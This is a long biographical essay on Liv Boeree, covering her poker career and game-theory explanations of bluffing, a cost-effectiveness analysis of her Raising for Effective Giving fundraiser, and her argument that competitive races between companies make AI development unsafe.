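# Liv Boeree: poker, effective altruism and AI risk communication

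## Physics, professional poker and thinking in probabilities

Liv Boeree (born 1984) is a British science communicator and former professional poker player who hosts the Win-Win podcast and speaks about competition and the risks of artificial intelligence. In 2014 she co-founded Raising for Effective Giving, a charity fundraiser based on effective altruism, a set of ideas and a community focused on using evidence and reasoning to do the most good with limited money and time. Much of her later work concerns AI alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. She matters to AI risk communication because she reaches people outside the research world through poker, television and podcasts, and explains the subject with game theory she first used as a professional poker player.

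### From Manchester to the Bahamas

Boeree finished a first-class degree in physics with astrophysics at the University of Manchester in 2005 and planned to do a master's and a doctorate. But she had student debt, and she told the physician Eric Topol in *Liv Boeree*, an episode of his podcast Ground Truths, that she started applying to television game shows for the money. One show was for poker beginners and offered the winner £100,000. Its loose premise was to find out which personality type learns the game best. She didn't win, but she loved the game and put physics on hold to see whether she could make a career of it.

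In April 2010 she won the European Poker Tour's main event in Sanremo, Italy, and its €1.25 million first prize. It was then the largest poker tournament ever held in Europe. The site PokerStars sponsored her from that September. In 2017 she and Igor Kurganov, a fellow professional and her co-founder at the fundraiser, won a tag-team event at the World Series of Poker for $273,964 and a bracelet, the series' trophy. She left PokerStars and retired from professional play in November 2019.

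In December 2024, she finished fourth out of 1,978 entries in a $25,000 World Series event in the Bahamas. She won $2.8 million and pledged a fifth of it to charity. Card Player (2024), a poker magazine, reported that this was the largest single payout a woman had ever earned, about $51,000 more than Wenling Gao won as runner-up in the World Series' online main event of 2020.

That record appears to stand in 2026. Kristen Foxen, the Canadian who leads the women's all-time money list, had won more than $20.7 million by June, but her largest single payout was $1,773,083, according to Card Player (2026). Card Player put Natasha Mercier's prize at $1.8 million when she reached the final table of the same Bahamas event in 2025. Both payouts are about a million dollars below the record, though somebody else may have won more. Boeree was still fourth on the women's list in January 2026, behind Foxen,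 Vanessa Selbst and Kathy Liebert, according to PokerNews' *Kristen Foxen*.

Boeree's tournament winnings are an imperfect measure of her skill, because most of the money came from two results. Before the Bahamas, Card Player's *Poker Leaderboard* ranked her seventh among women with $3,691,323. By March 2025 it ranked her fourth with $6,501,275 from 96 cashes (finishes that win any money). The Bahamas tournament, five years after she retired, supplied about 43% of that total. Together with Sanremo, worth roughly $1.7 million at the exchange rate of the day, it accounts for more than two-thirds. The totals also don't subtract entry fees.

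It is hard to judge skill from such an uneven record, and tournaments produce uneven records by design. In the Bahamas, 299 entries won something and the rest got nothing. Boeree bet her last chips on a pair of fours against an ace and an eight, which is close to a coin toss. An ace came and she was knocked out, one place short of a prize $800,000 larger.

### Luck, equilibrium and the arithmetic of a bluff

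Boeree places poker between roulette, which is all luck, and chess, which is nearly all skill, and she thinks skill matters more the longer people play. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022, she guessed that she would beat Fridman 52% or 53% of the time over ten hands, and 98% or 99% of the time over 10,000.

Her two off-the-cuff guesses are surprisingly consistent. If hands are roughly independent, the better player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of hands, while the typical random swing, or standard deviation, grows only with the square root of that number. A 53% chance of being ahead corresponds to an expected lead of about 0.075 standard deviations. Over a thousand times as many hands, the expected lead, measured in standard deviations, grows by the square root of 1,000, about 31.6, to roughly 2.4, which gives a 99% chance of being ahead.

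Expected value adds up over those hands. It is the average result of a choice, found by weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Suppose the pot holds $100 and an opponent bets another $100. Calling risks $100 to win $200. A player who will win 40% of the time makes an average profit of $20 (0.4 × $200 − 0.6 × $100), so calling is right even though it loses six times in ten.

The opponent is thinking too, and poker is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one side wins, the others lose (ignoring the house's fee). The standard tool for such games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Boeree explains it with a game of rock-paper-scissors against a stranger for all your money. The safe plan is to choose at random, giving each throw a one-third chance. The stranger then can't beat you on average, and if the stranger does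 the same, neither of you can do better by changing strategy alone.

Now suppose the stranger throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Random play still breaks even. Always throwing paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and ties a quarter, for an average profit of a quarter of the stake per round, but the stranger can exploit this strategy after noticing it.

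Game-theory-optimal play is the poker counterpart of random throwing: a strategy that no opponent can exploit, though it may earn less than exploiting a weak opponent's mistakes. Boeree describes it as minimising losses. Her own approach was to start from it and then deviate when she saw someone playing badly. (Strictly, the no-loss guarantee covers two players. At a fuller table, two opponents' choices can between them hurt a third who is playing an equilibrium strategy.)

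Bluffing is where this stops being abstract. Take the last round of betting in a hand. The pot is P, and the bettor puts in B with either a hand that is sure to win or a bluff that is sure to lose if someone calls. The other player's hand beats only the bluffs. If a fraction q of the bets are bluffs, the expected value of calling is

q(P + B) − (1 − q)B

Folding is worth zero, so the caller is indifferent when q = B/(P + 2B). For a pot-sized bet, where B equals P, q is one-third. Of thirty $100 bets into a $100 pot, ten should be bluffs. A player who calls every time then wins $200 ten times, loses $100 twenty times, and breaks even. If the bettor bluffs more often than that, always calling makes money. If the bettor bluffs less, the caller should fold every time, which is why, as Boeree told Topol, nobody calls a player who only bets good hands. The caller's target is to call P/(P + B) of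 the time, or half the time against a pot-sized bet, because a bluff that risks B to win P then breaks even.

The bluff Boeree remembers best came early in her career, in a €25,000 tournament in Monte Carlo that she had entered by winning a cheaper qualifier. Her opponent was Phil Ivey, one of the most intimidating players in the game. She admits that the details are hazy, but she recalls holding two clubs, with two more among the first three shared cards. One more club would have given her a flush, a very strong hand, and she had about a 35% chance of getting it from the two cards to come. Players call a bet with such a hand a semi-bluff, because it can win either if the hand improves or if the other player folds. No club came, but she bet everything and Ivey folded.

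She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that by then fear had shut off the logical part of her mind and she no longer knew whether the bluff was good. It worked, but that doesn't show it was a good bluff.

### Solvers and Libratus

When Boeree started, nobody could check such frequencies for a realistic hand. The best players relied on intuition and often couldn't explain their own decisions, because poker had no vocabulary for optimal strategy. Online poker changed that by saving every hand as data, and programs called solvers later made it possible to compute near-optimal play. A player enters a situation, such as holding a jack and nine of one suit and facing a bet of a given size when the shared cards are a king, a ten and a four. The solver then plays a huge number of hands against itself until it converges on how often to bet, call or bluff with each type of holding. Professionals try to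 memorise these ratios.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Liv Boeree on Healthy vs Unhealthy Competition*, she said that one such run took about eight hours in 2015-16. By 2023, the latest figure she had heard was about ten seconds. If both numbers are right, runs became nearly three thousand times faster, which turned a study aid into something an online opponent could consult mid-hand. She said she wouldn't recommend that anyone become a professional now, especially online.

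Boeree's example of how strange good play can look is Libratus, the Carnegie Mellon University program that beat top professionals at two-player poker in 2017. Boeree, who was not among those players, recalled in conversation that it would bet a tenth of the pot or six times the pot, whereas people usually bet less than the pot and rarely more than twice it. The bluffing formula helps explain the large bets. At six times the pot, 6/13 of the bets, or 46%, can be bluffs, and the caller needs to call only one time in seven. People with no practice against such bets would probably call far too often or far too rarely. In poker, unlike rock-paper-scissors, an equilibrium strategy profits from many kinds of mistake even if the player using it doesn't notice them.

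### The lessons she draws

Boeree's best-known statement of what poker taught her is a short TED talk from 2018, which HOPE English reproduces in full. The first lesson is to separate luck from skill, which she illustrates with her own slump. She had been playing full-time for about a year when she won in Sanremo, and she concluded that she must be brilliant. She studied less and entered the biggest tournaments she could, against the best players in the world. Her profits fell for a long time before she accepted that she had overestimated herself. The story is unflattering and probably true in outline, but ordinary luck would also produce a losing run after a big win. She can't be sure how much overconfidence contributed to the slump or how much skill contributed to the win.

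Her next piece of advice is to replace vague words with numbers. When asked whether she will come to something that evening, she says "60 percent" where others would say "probably". She had polled her Twitter followers on what "probably" meant, and their answers varied very widely. The poll is weak evidence about people in general, but it shows that the word can mislead. The talk doesn't cover calibration. A stated 60% is informative only if things the speaker rates at 60% happen about six times in ten, and checking this requires a written record of forecasts. Poker players get similar feedback quickly through the money they win or lose, but people estimating the odds of a career change or a war mostly don't.

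In 2018 Boeree called "trust your soul" terrible advice. She said gut feeling works in areas where a person has a lot of experience, like parking a car or sensing that a friend is angry, but has no data to draw on when choosing a career or a spouse. She based this on studies she had read but did not name. By 2022 she was giving intuition more room, and said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the last remaining art in poker is deciding when to believe a gut feeling that contradicts the mathematics. She also mentioned Phil Hellmuth, who had coached her on that first television show, as an awkward case. She described his plays as "so far from game theory optimal", yet he had won 16 World Series bracelets when nobody else had more than about ten.

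Boeree half-jokes that Hellmuth bends reality, but her own account also suggests a more ordinary explanation for his success. He wins in big fields full of amateurs, and she thinks specialists in a high-stakes cash game would get him "ripped apart". Equilibrium play wins less against weak players than a strategy that exploits their mistakes. By the standard of her TED talk, his decades of hands against amateurs should also make his gut feelings worth something.

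She also recommends betting on beliefs. She calls a bet "a tax on nonsense", since people often back down from a claim once money is involved, and agreeing on terms forces both sides to think. When Kurganov claimed to have kept some fitness from his running days, a friend doubted it, and they looked for a mile time at which each would be equally happy to take either side of an even-odds bet. They settled on seven minutes, and he made it despite the heat and poor pacing. Bets can also test any stated level of confidence. Someone who is truly 80% sure should be willing to risk up to four pounds to win one.

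Betting has limits, some of which came up in the same Hear This Idea conversation. Boeree objects to bets that pay desperate people to harm themselves, and found it distasteful when an acquaintance bet on whether her own relationship would last. Her interviewer pointed out that naming odds on a friend's success can change how hard the friend tries, and so change the odds. Refusing to bet does not prove that a claim was nonsense, because people also refuse when they are short of money or suspect that the other side knows more.

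Nearly all the evidence that poker taught Boeree to think in probabilities is her own testimony. Her prize money is on public record and anyone can check the algebra of a bluff, but no comparable record shows that playing poker improves judgement away from the table. Nor is there one for her remark that poker players are more honest than the average person. Asked on the podcast Hear This Idea whether poker trains such people or merely attracts them, she said it was probably both, since the game appeals to those who already like abstract, mathematical problems and are willing to go against the grain. She has also wondered whether her science degree helped her at poker, which would mean she had some of these habits of mind before she started playing. A real test would follow beginners for a few years, alongside similar people who never took up the game, and score both groups' forecasts on questions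 unrelated to poker.

She has since disowned some of what she learned from poker, at least outside the game. She told Topol that winning at poker takes a cutthroat streak, which she doesn't want to see in the people who run AI companies. Her interest in charity came from a meeting around 2014 more than from probabilistic thinking. A group of Swiss philosophers, one of whom was playing poker to give the winnings away, met her, Kurganov and a few other players and made the case for giving to charity.

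## Raising for Effective Giving and her ties to effective altruism

The poker player in that Swiss group was Stefan Huber, and on Hear This Idea Boeree gave him particular credit for catching the players' interest. Another member, the philosopher Adriano Mannino, had been struggling to sell effective altruism to the general public. Calling some charities especially effective implies that others are less effective, and newspapers had objected that all altruism deserves the same praise. Goldstein (2014), in *Poker Players Use Science To Effectively Give To Charities*, reported that Mannino needed people who had money, were a little coldhearted and understood ranking. Boeree and a few fellow professionals had been asking each other what they contributed to the world besides winning money for themselves. She had dinner with Mannino in Switzerland and told Goldstein, "They completely sold me."

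Philipp Gruissem, a German professional who won about $4.5 million in tournaments in 2013, seems to have taken up effective giving earlier. In Fast's *Q&A With Poker Super High Roller Extraordinaire Philipp Gruissem*, an interview from early 2014, he describes getting bored after four or five years of nonstop poker and deciding to give away a tenth of his earnings as an effective altruist. He compared charities by the hours of schooling they produced per dollar, which led him to the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, a charity that treats parasitic worm infections. So at least one founder was already giving before Raising for Effective Giving existed, and his later donations can't be credited entirely to it.

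Raising for Effective Giving started on 3 July 2014 at the World Series of Poker in Las Vegas. Sources disagree about who founded it. EA Forum's *Raising for Effective Giving*, which cites the fundraiser's own team page, lists Boeree, Kurganov, Gruissem and Huber. Goldstein credits Boeree and Mannino "along with a few other people". The Effective Altruism Foundation, the parent organisation, says that it founded the project itself. These accounts can be reconciled, since the players represented the project publicly and supplied contacts, while the foundation's Swiss predecessors paid its costs, which were 47,812 Swiss francs in 2014.

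### Pledges, rankings and the people who lose

Players who joined promised at least 2% of any winnings and wore an REG patch at the table. Staff recommended a handful of charities, chosen largely by how much good each did per dollar, with the cost of saving a life as a key measure. The early list included charities that hand out deworming pills and malaria nets, and left out the best-known charities. Boeree rejected the complaint that nobody should apply mathematics to lives. She told Goldstein that people can use mathematics to help others or "stick your head in the sand and make bad decisions".

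Martin Jacobson gave the fundraiser its best early publicity by wearing the patch while winning the 2014 world championship and its $10 million prize, and he later gave $250,000. Boeree had a bad few months after the launch and had no winnings to share. Since tournament money goes to so few people, pledges bring in very uneven sums, and the fundraiser came to depend on a few large donations from high-stakes players.

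In Zhang (2016), *The poker pro who wants to save the world*, Boeree argues that a donor, unlike a poker player, should put everything on the option with the highest expected impact instead of splitting the money between charities. Suppose a donation would have a 10% chance of saving 100 lives at one charity and would certainly save eight at another. Giving it all to the first would save ten lives on average, while splitting it evenly would save nine. A poker player who staked everything on gambles like the first would soon be broke, but one donor's failed gamble doesn't stop other donors from funding other work. The argument depends on estimates good enough to compare charities, and it weakens once a donation is large enough to use up a charity's best opportunities.

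Poker was also an awkward source of money for charity. Dan Colman, who had just won the One Drop, a very large charity tournament, wrote in July 2014 that poker's losers lose far more than its winners win, and that many can't afford it. The fundraiser's co-founders answered in GBS Schweiz's *Helping people through poker* (2014). They agreed about the losers, but argued that if an altruistic professional stayed away, somebody else would win the same money and probably give less to charity. They weighed the remaining harm against the benefits of giving, claiming that $500 a year could protect 1,000 children from parasitic worms.

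This is a decent argument for one more person playing poker professionally, but a weaker one for a publicity campaign that makes professional poker look admirable. The co-founders conceded that new professionals make the game a bit more attractive to newcomers. They never estimated the harm, which is odd for a project built on quantifying good and bad outcomes.

### Dickens's case for funding it

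The co-founders' question about what would have happened otherwise also applies to donations. A fundraiser deserves credit only for counterfactual donations, which are money that donors would not have given without the fundraiser's work.

Dickens (2015), an effective altruist who spent about 100 hours comparing charities, thought the fundraiser did well on this test because most of its poker players had not been involved in the movement before. He decided to give it his entire donation budget for the year. The fundraiser had reported raising $10 for every dollar it spent in 2014, and by mid-2015 some of the money it raised had also gone to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does research on AI safety.

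He then discounted the money according to where it went. The fundraiser had moved $617,000 in its first four quarters, and he put its expenses at $100,000. He counted a dollar to MIRI as 1 and a dollar to other causes as 0.1 to 0.5. He gave the lowest weight to a mixed group, mostly charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. With these weights, the fundraiser produced about $1.60 of MIRI-equivalent donations per dollar spent. A second set of weights, favouring animal charities, gave about $1.50. Funding the fundraiser therefore looked slightly better than giving directly, whether a donor favoured MIRI or animal charities.

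The margin is thinner than he suggested. His own totals imply a raw return of about six to one over the four quarters, rather than ten to one. About $178,000 (29%) of the money went to the fundraiser's parent organisation, and the foundation later removed such gifts from its figures for 2014 and 2015. Without them, the return is 4.4 to one. MIRI's entire $53,000 arrived in a single quarter, and excluding it cuts the AI-weighted return to $1.03, roughly break-even.

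Dickens acknowledged that he might be wrong about the multiplier. He also worried about a "meta trap", in which donors keep funding organisations that promote giving and too little money reaches the actual work.

In a follow-up that November, *More on REG's Room for More Funding*, Dickens guessed that the fundraiser could use about another $100,000. Staff had told him that about 70% of high-earning poker players already knew of it, and he expected returns to fall quickly once it had doubled in size. It could also expand into daily fantasy sports, in which people pick line-ups of real athletes and bet on how they perform, but New York had just declared these contests illegal gambling. Dickens estimated that this made the fundraiser only 4% less attractive, assuming that the daily fantasy sports market would shrink by 20% and that a fifth of the fundraiser's money would come from that market.

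A more doubtful commenter on the post argued that top poker players are minor celebrities who care about their image and meet each other constantly, whereas successful fantasy players tend to work alone and have no public profile. The legal trouble could also spread to other states. Dickens later added a note at the top of the post saying that his information was out of date and that he wouldn't give more without first learning how the fundraiser would use it.

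The commenter was right. In its plans for 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that significant further growth in poker was "intractable" and that attempts to expand into fantasy sports, e-sports and finance had failed. Dickens's hope that more money would reach AI safety came closer to being fulfilled. Two online poker companies had given over $300,000 through the fundraiser, much of it to MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2018, about 34% of the fundraiser's money went to longtermist charities, which try to improve the far future, partly by reducing risks from AI.

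### The 2018 accounts

The foundation had hoped the fundraiser would bring in $2 million in 2018 but credited it with $5.16 million, despite cutting staff time considerably and making little effort to find new donors.

The Effective Altruism Foundation published joint accounts for the fundraiser and a regranting service, which let people in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands deduct donations to foreign charities from their taxes. The two projects together recorded $9,968,506 in donations. The foundation judged $5,545,762 of this, or 56%, to be counterfactual, and reported expenses of $171,263. It printed a return of $34 per dollar spent, but its own figures give about $32.

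The expenses don't include what the staff could have donated if they had worked elsewhere. The two projects used the equivalent of 1.5 full-time employees, and the foundation assumed that a full-time employee could have given away $250,000 a year by taking a very well-paid job. Adding the resulting $375,000 raises the full cost to $546,263 and lowers the return to about $10 per dollar.

The average hides a large difference between the projects:

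| 2018 | Both projects | Fundraiser | Regranting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Counterfactual donations | $5.55 million | $5.16 million | $0.39 million |
| Expenses | $171,263 | $68,505 | $102,758 |
| Staff opportunity cost | $375,000 | $150,000 | $225,000 |
| Return per dollar of expenses | 32 | 75 | 3.8 |
| Return per dollar of full cost | 10 | 24 | 1.2 |

Regranting did poorly because donors would have given most of the money anyway. The foundation assumed that, without the tax deduction, a donor with a marginal tax rate of t would still have given √(1 − t) times as much. At the 33% rate it used for Germany, only about 18% of each gift was attributable to the service.

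The 40/60 division of costs is rough, since the foundation had no separate accounts for the two projects and used a formula based on the number and size of donations. But even if the fundraiser had covered all the costs of both, it would have returned about $9 per dollar spent.

The Double Up Drive is a bigger uncertainty. The fundraiser helped run this campaign that December, and wealthy donors matched what the public gave. It raised $5,437,174, exactly half of it from the matching donors. The foundation credited the fundraiser with $3,251,377, or 60% of the total.

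It was strict about crediting the public's half to the Drive. For everyone who gave at least $10,000, staff looked at past donations and asked the donor and the charity how much the donor would have given anyway. If they learned nothing, they attributed only 10% of the gift to the Drive. The attributed share averaged 15%, which they then applied to smaller donors. The credit came to $532,790, about a fifth of what the public gave.

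The foundation didn't apply the same scrutiny to the matchers. It counted all $2,718,587 they gave, on the grounds that they had learned about effective altruism through the fundraiser. But that doesn't establish what they would otherwise have done with their money years later. The professional player Dan Smith, who founded the Drive in 2014 according to The Life You Can Save's *You Donate. They Match.*, had his own ways of choosing charities. PokerGO News' *Smith Scores Seven Figures for Charity* describes him picking three from GiveWell's list and adding others that gave him "warm and fuzzy feelings". An earlier campaign of his had raised $1.7 million, including more than $1 million from two brothers who were stars of daily fantasy sports, according to Card Player's *Poker Pro Dan Smith Raises $1.7M In Charity Drive*.

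Perhaps none of this would have happened without the fundraiser, which began the same year and knew the same players. But giving it full credit is the most generous possible assumption, and that assumption accounts for more than half of its 2018 total. If the matchers' donations were credited at 15%, like those of the large public donors, the return on full cost would still be good, but it would fall from 10 to about 6 for the two projects together and from 24 to 13 for the fundraiser alone.

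Dividing one year's donations by the same year's costs also overstates the return for 2018, because the foundation attributed the money mainly to work done in earlier years. The lifetime totals avoid this problem. The foundation reports that since 2014 it has advised more than 500 donors and raised over $14 million in counterfactual donations, on expenses of just over $500,000. Over $6 million went to global poverty, over $3 million to animal welfare and over $3.5 million to reducing risks from emerging technologies. Its stated return of 29 to one leaves out staff opportunity costs, so it isn't comparable with the 10 to one for 2018. If the lifetime total includes all of the 2018 matching money, that money makes up nearly a fifth of it.

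The foundation did not date these totals. It published them alongside changes from late 2021 and listed a Swiss vote on factory farming as upcoming. The vote took place in September 2022, so the totals are probably from the first half of that year or a little earlier.

The fundraiser has almost certainly stopped operating. By the end of 2019, the Effective Altruism Foundation had decided to maintain it without expanding it, because raising money for others did little for the foundation's new priority, research on preventing extreme suffering caused by AI. The foundation now describes itself as "no longer active as of 2025", though it doesn't seem to have announced a closing date for the fundraiser. Smith's Double Up Drive was still operating in 2025, when it raised $1,153,848 for ten charities.

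### Her own giving

Boeree has other ties to effective altruism. In 2017 she joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, and in 2020 she became an ambassador for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors on reducing global catastrophic risks. Both dates come from a biography that was online in March 2026. The Institute of Art and Ideas, which hosts public debates, says that she works with Longview "today", but its profile is undated, so it is uncertain whether she still holds the role. High Impact Athletes, which encourages sportspeople to give to charity, features her among its athletes.

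Her largest known donation is the $560,000 she gave to fight factory farming, a fifth of her prize from the Bahamas in December 2024. According to WPT's *Liv Boeree Donates Half a Million of Historic WSOP Score*, she made the promise aloud on the first day of the tournament, after seeing a story on social media. In Premiere Speakers' *Wow!*, she says she made it before the tournament started. Either way, she promised before she knew what she would win. The tournament had $50 million in prizes and 1,978 entries, or about $25,000 per entry, so the promise had an expected cost of about $5,000 for a player of average skill.

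The foundation's own test would reduce her credit here too. If she was keeping her 10% pledge, she already owed about $280,000 of the prize to effective charities, and only the other half was a new commitment. She did choose the cause herself, though. She called factory farming "literally the worst thing on earth" and has since publicly supported Animal Equality's *It's Your Move*, a campaign that matched donations up to $50,000. When she left the tournament, she hadn't yet decided which charities would get her winnings, but said she knew people who could tell her.

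## Her argument that competition makes AI development unsafe

Boeree's main statement of this argument is "The dark side of competition in AI", a talk she gave in October 2023 at a TED conference on AI. She argues that competitors often do things they would rather not do because they think "if I don't, someone else will", and that this is now happening to the companies building AI. The fundraiser's founders used similar reasoning in 2014 to defend professional poker, saying that if a generous player stayed away, somebody else would win the same money.

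### The talk, step by step

Boeree begins with competition that benefits everybody, such as carmakers competing to make safer cars and solar companies to make more efficient panels. Then she turns to beauty filters, AI tools that subtly alter a face in a photograph. Influencers who use them get more attention, so their rivals use them too, until they all suffer the drawbacks with little advantage over one another. News editors face similar pressure to use headlines that frighten or enrage people. She traces plastic pollution, deforestation and greenhouse gases to the same mechanism. According to Video Highlight's *The Dark Side of Competition in AI*, a summary of the talk, she regards the deeper problem as one of game theory and doesn't put all the blame on capitalism.

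AI companies race for computing power, money and talent. Boeree imagines a chief executive who believes the company's team could build powerful AI safely if it took its time. Going slowly might let a less cautious team deploy its system first, so the chief executive speeds up, and safety testing suffers. Investors who want quick returns also press the company to move faster. Boeree sees much higher stakes here than with filters, because she expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work, to change the world as much as farming or industry did.

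She thinks regulation can help but that the leaders of AI companies have the most influence. She says they should be willing to give up some success for the common good, and that their companies could compete over who has the best security or does the most alignment research.

Boeree's argument depends on alignment being difficult. She told Topol in January 2024 that if it were trivially easy, "we would want more competition", since the benefits would arrive sooner. As evidence that it isn't easy, she cited GPT-4, which OpenAI tested for six months but users pushed into unintended behaviour within days. She seems to have mixed up two launches, because the front-page story she mentioned was probably about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran an early version of GPT-4 a month before OpenAI released the model. Either launch supports her modest point that months of testing didn't make the system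 reliable.

### Moloch and the fish farms

Boeree uses "Moloch trap" to mean a multipolar trap, in which each competitor's incentives lead to a result that is worse for all of them. Moloch is a god in the Bible whose worshippers sacrificed their children, which Boeree says they did to win wars. She credits the idea to the blogger Scott Alexander. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", where Moloch stands for whatever makes civilisation so much worse than it could be. The name has since spread into AI research. In *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a writer at the linguistics blog Language Log was puzzled to find it in the title of an AI paper and followed the paper's bibliography to Alexander and then to Ginsberg.

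One of Alexander's examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each earning $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm in the lake, including itself, $1 a month, so with no filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. But a farmer who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses only $1 to the extra waste, whatever the others are doing. The other farms lose $999 in total. Once 400 farmers have switched off their filters, they earn $600 each, less than when everyone filtered, while those still filtering earn $300. None of the 400 can earn more by switching a filter back on alone.

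Boeree's favourite analogy is a stadium where everyone is sitting comfortably until a few people near the front stand up for a better view. The people behind them must then stand to see, and soon the whole crowd is standing, with tired legs and no better view than before. The stadium is too noisy for everyone to agree to sit down.

The beauty filter example comes from her own experience. She said on Hear This Idea that filtered photographs of her got more likes, but that seeing them made her stop liking the originals. Other influencers told her that the filters made them feel terrible too. Yet she gained followers when she took a public stand against filters, she said in *Win-Win vs. Moloch, the many-headed monster that may consume us all* (2023), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast Clearer Thinking. So at least one person benefited from opting out, though the same stand might not have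 helped an influencer who took it after many others had.

Boeree likes the name Moloch because people remember stories with villains, and she is clear that there is no real demon. But the term's breadth is a weakness. She told Clearer Thinking that Moloch is "basically all of our biggest problems", and using one word for headlines, cattle ranching and nuclear arms doesn't explain what the incentives are in any one of them. A lot depends on what those incentives are in AI development.

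### Two laboratories

Suppose there are only two laboratories, and each can either be careful or rush. These payoffs are made up, and a higher number is better for the laboratory making the choice.

| The laboratory's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Be careful | 3 | 1 |
| Rush | 4 | 2 |

A laboratory earns 4 instead of 3 by rushing if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival also rushes. Each laboratory therefore rushes, and both get 2 when they could have had 3 if both had been careful. Mutual rushing is the only Nash equilibrium. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Boeree calls the simplest form of the trap when the players meet only once. Promises don't help, because a laboratory gains by breaking its promise even when it is certain that the other will keep its own.

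Suppose an accident would also hurt the laboratory that caused it, and this risk cuts the payoff from rushing alone from 4 to 2.5. A laboratory with a careful rival now does better by being careful too, because it gets 3 instead of 2.5. Mutual rushing is still an equilibrium, but so is mutual care. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A laboratory that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p expects 3p + (1 − p) from being careful and 2.5p + 2(1 − p) from rushing. Care is the better choice when p is above two-thirds, so good enough evidence that the rival will be careful could end the race without punishment.

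That gets harder as the field grows. If one rival who rushes can spoil things for everyone who is careful, and each rival is independently 90% likely to be careful, the chance that three rivals are all careful is 73%, which is high enough. With four rivals it is 66%, just too low. Boeree uses similar arithmetic for doping at the Olympics. If each of 30 opponents has a 5% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheats is 79%, and an athlete may feel foolish for staying clean.

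The chief executive in her talk is playing an assurance game, because he or she would happily be careful if the others were and rushes only because they might not be. To show that the chief executive is trapped, Boeree needs at least one competitor with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. If one laboratory still expects 4 from rushing alone, it will rush whatever its rival does. The rival will then rush as well, because it gets 2 if both rush and 1 if it alone is careful. Boeree came close to saying this on Clearer Thinking, where she said that the process often starts with a few people selfish enough to do the bad thing first. But an unselfish chief executive who sincerely thinks an accident is very unlikely will also expect 4 from rushing alone, and people in AI disagree enormously about how likely accidents are.

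The numbers in the table also depend on her condition about alignment. If alignment were trivially easy, rushing would sacrifice nothing, and the 2s for mutual rushing would be too low. If it were very hard and every company knew it, fear of an accident would restrain them all to some extent. Companies are most likely to be trapped when the danger is real but at least one of them doubts it, or expects other people to bear most of the harm.

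Competing repeatedly would also weaken the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each laboratory is careful until the other rushes, then always rushes. A laboratory that rushes first gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round, so it does at least as well by staying careful if it values each round at least half as much as the one before. AI companies compete repeatedly, since they release new models every few months. But they can't easily see how much testing a rival skipped, and if the first company to build AGI wins for good, there is no later round in which to punish it for rushing.

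People may also be less selfish than these models assume. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* suggests that Alexander's pessimism largely disappears if people are 95% selfish instead of completely selfish. That wouldn't be enough by itself in the fish-farm example, where a farmer who counted the neighbours' losses at 5% would weigh about $50 against a gain of $299. Concern for others could matter more in AI, because a serious accident might harm billions of people, and even a small weight on each would add up.

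### Poker and the AI race

Poker gave Boeree the vocabulary for all this, but the money on a poker table can't create a Moloch trap. Poker is zero-sum, so any result that is worse for one player is better for another, and no result is worse for everyone. The laboratories' payoffs, by contrast, add up to 6 when both are careful and 4 when both rush. The remedies are opposites as well. Poker players who agree to go easy on each other are colluding, which the rules forbid, whereas an agreement to go easy is what the two laboratories need. (The effort that surrounds poker isn't zero-sum. If every professional spends more hours memorising solver output, they may all end up more tired and no richer.)

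Experience in judging whether a poker opponent is bluffing also does not help someone estimate how likely an AI system is to cause a catastrophe, or how much of the damage its developer would suffer.

Boeree herself drew the contrast with poker, telling Topol that the cutthroat streak she doesn't want in AI leaders is useful in a game with clear boundaries, where everybody has opted in and outsiders suffer little. Her claim about outsiders is a bit generous to poker, given what the fundraiser's founders conceded about the people who lose. But the contrast holds, because AI has no agreed boundaries and most of the people it puts at risk never chose to take part. Their risk is an externality, a harm that falls on people outside the competition that causes it. The public could be worse off even if two companies both grew rich by rushing, and so weren't in a trap.

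Boeree was deeply bothered by a remark from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. He hoped Microsoft's new AI products would make Google respond, and said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". Boeree quoted the line in her talk without naming him, and said it reminded her of herself in her early twenties, when she was learning poker. The remark was a boast about competing products and doesn't show that either company skipped a safety test. Still, such attitudes matter in an assurance game, because being cautious seems foolish when a rival sounds eager to win whatever the consequences. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, even a less combative chief executive would have the same incentive to rush.

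### How countries escaped

Boeree's main reason for hope is that the world has escaped such traps before. In the talk, she gives the ozone layer and the reduction of nuclear arsenals as examples, and on podcasts she adds Antarctica. She told Clearer Thinking that poor information, low penalties, weak oversight and large numbers of players encourage these traps.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFCs, the gases in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Boeree says there was a massive economic incentive to keep using them. That was true for some companies, but for the United States the incentives favoured a ban. An official American analysis in 1988 found that cutting CFCs would pay for itself many times over through fewer skin cancers, even if no other country joined in. A few companies made most of the gases and could develop substitutes. The treaty restricted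 trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer countries to switch. In the table's terms, being careful was already the better choice for the most important player, the United States, and the treaty made it the better choice for the other countries too.

AI has few of these advantages. No substitute offers the same profits without the risk, and no government has an agreed estimate showing that it would gain by slowing down alone. The closest similarity is that only a small number of companies develop frontier AI.

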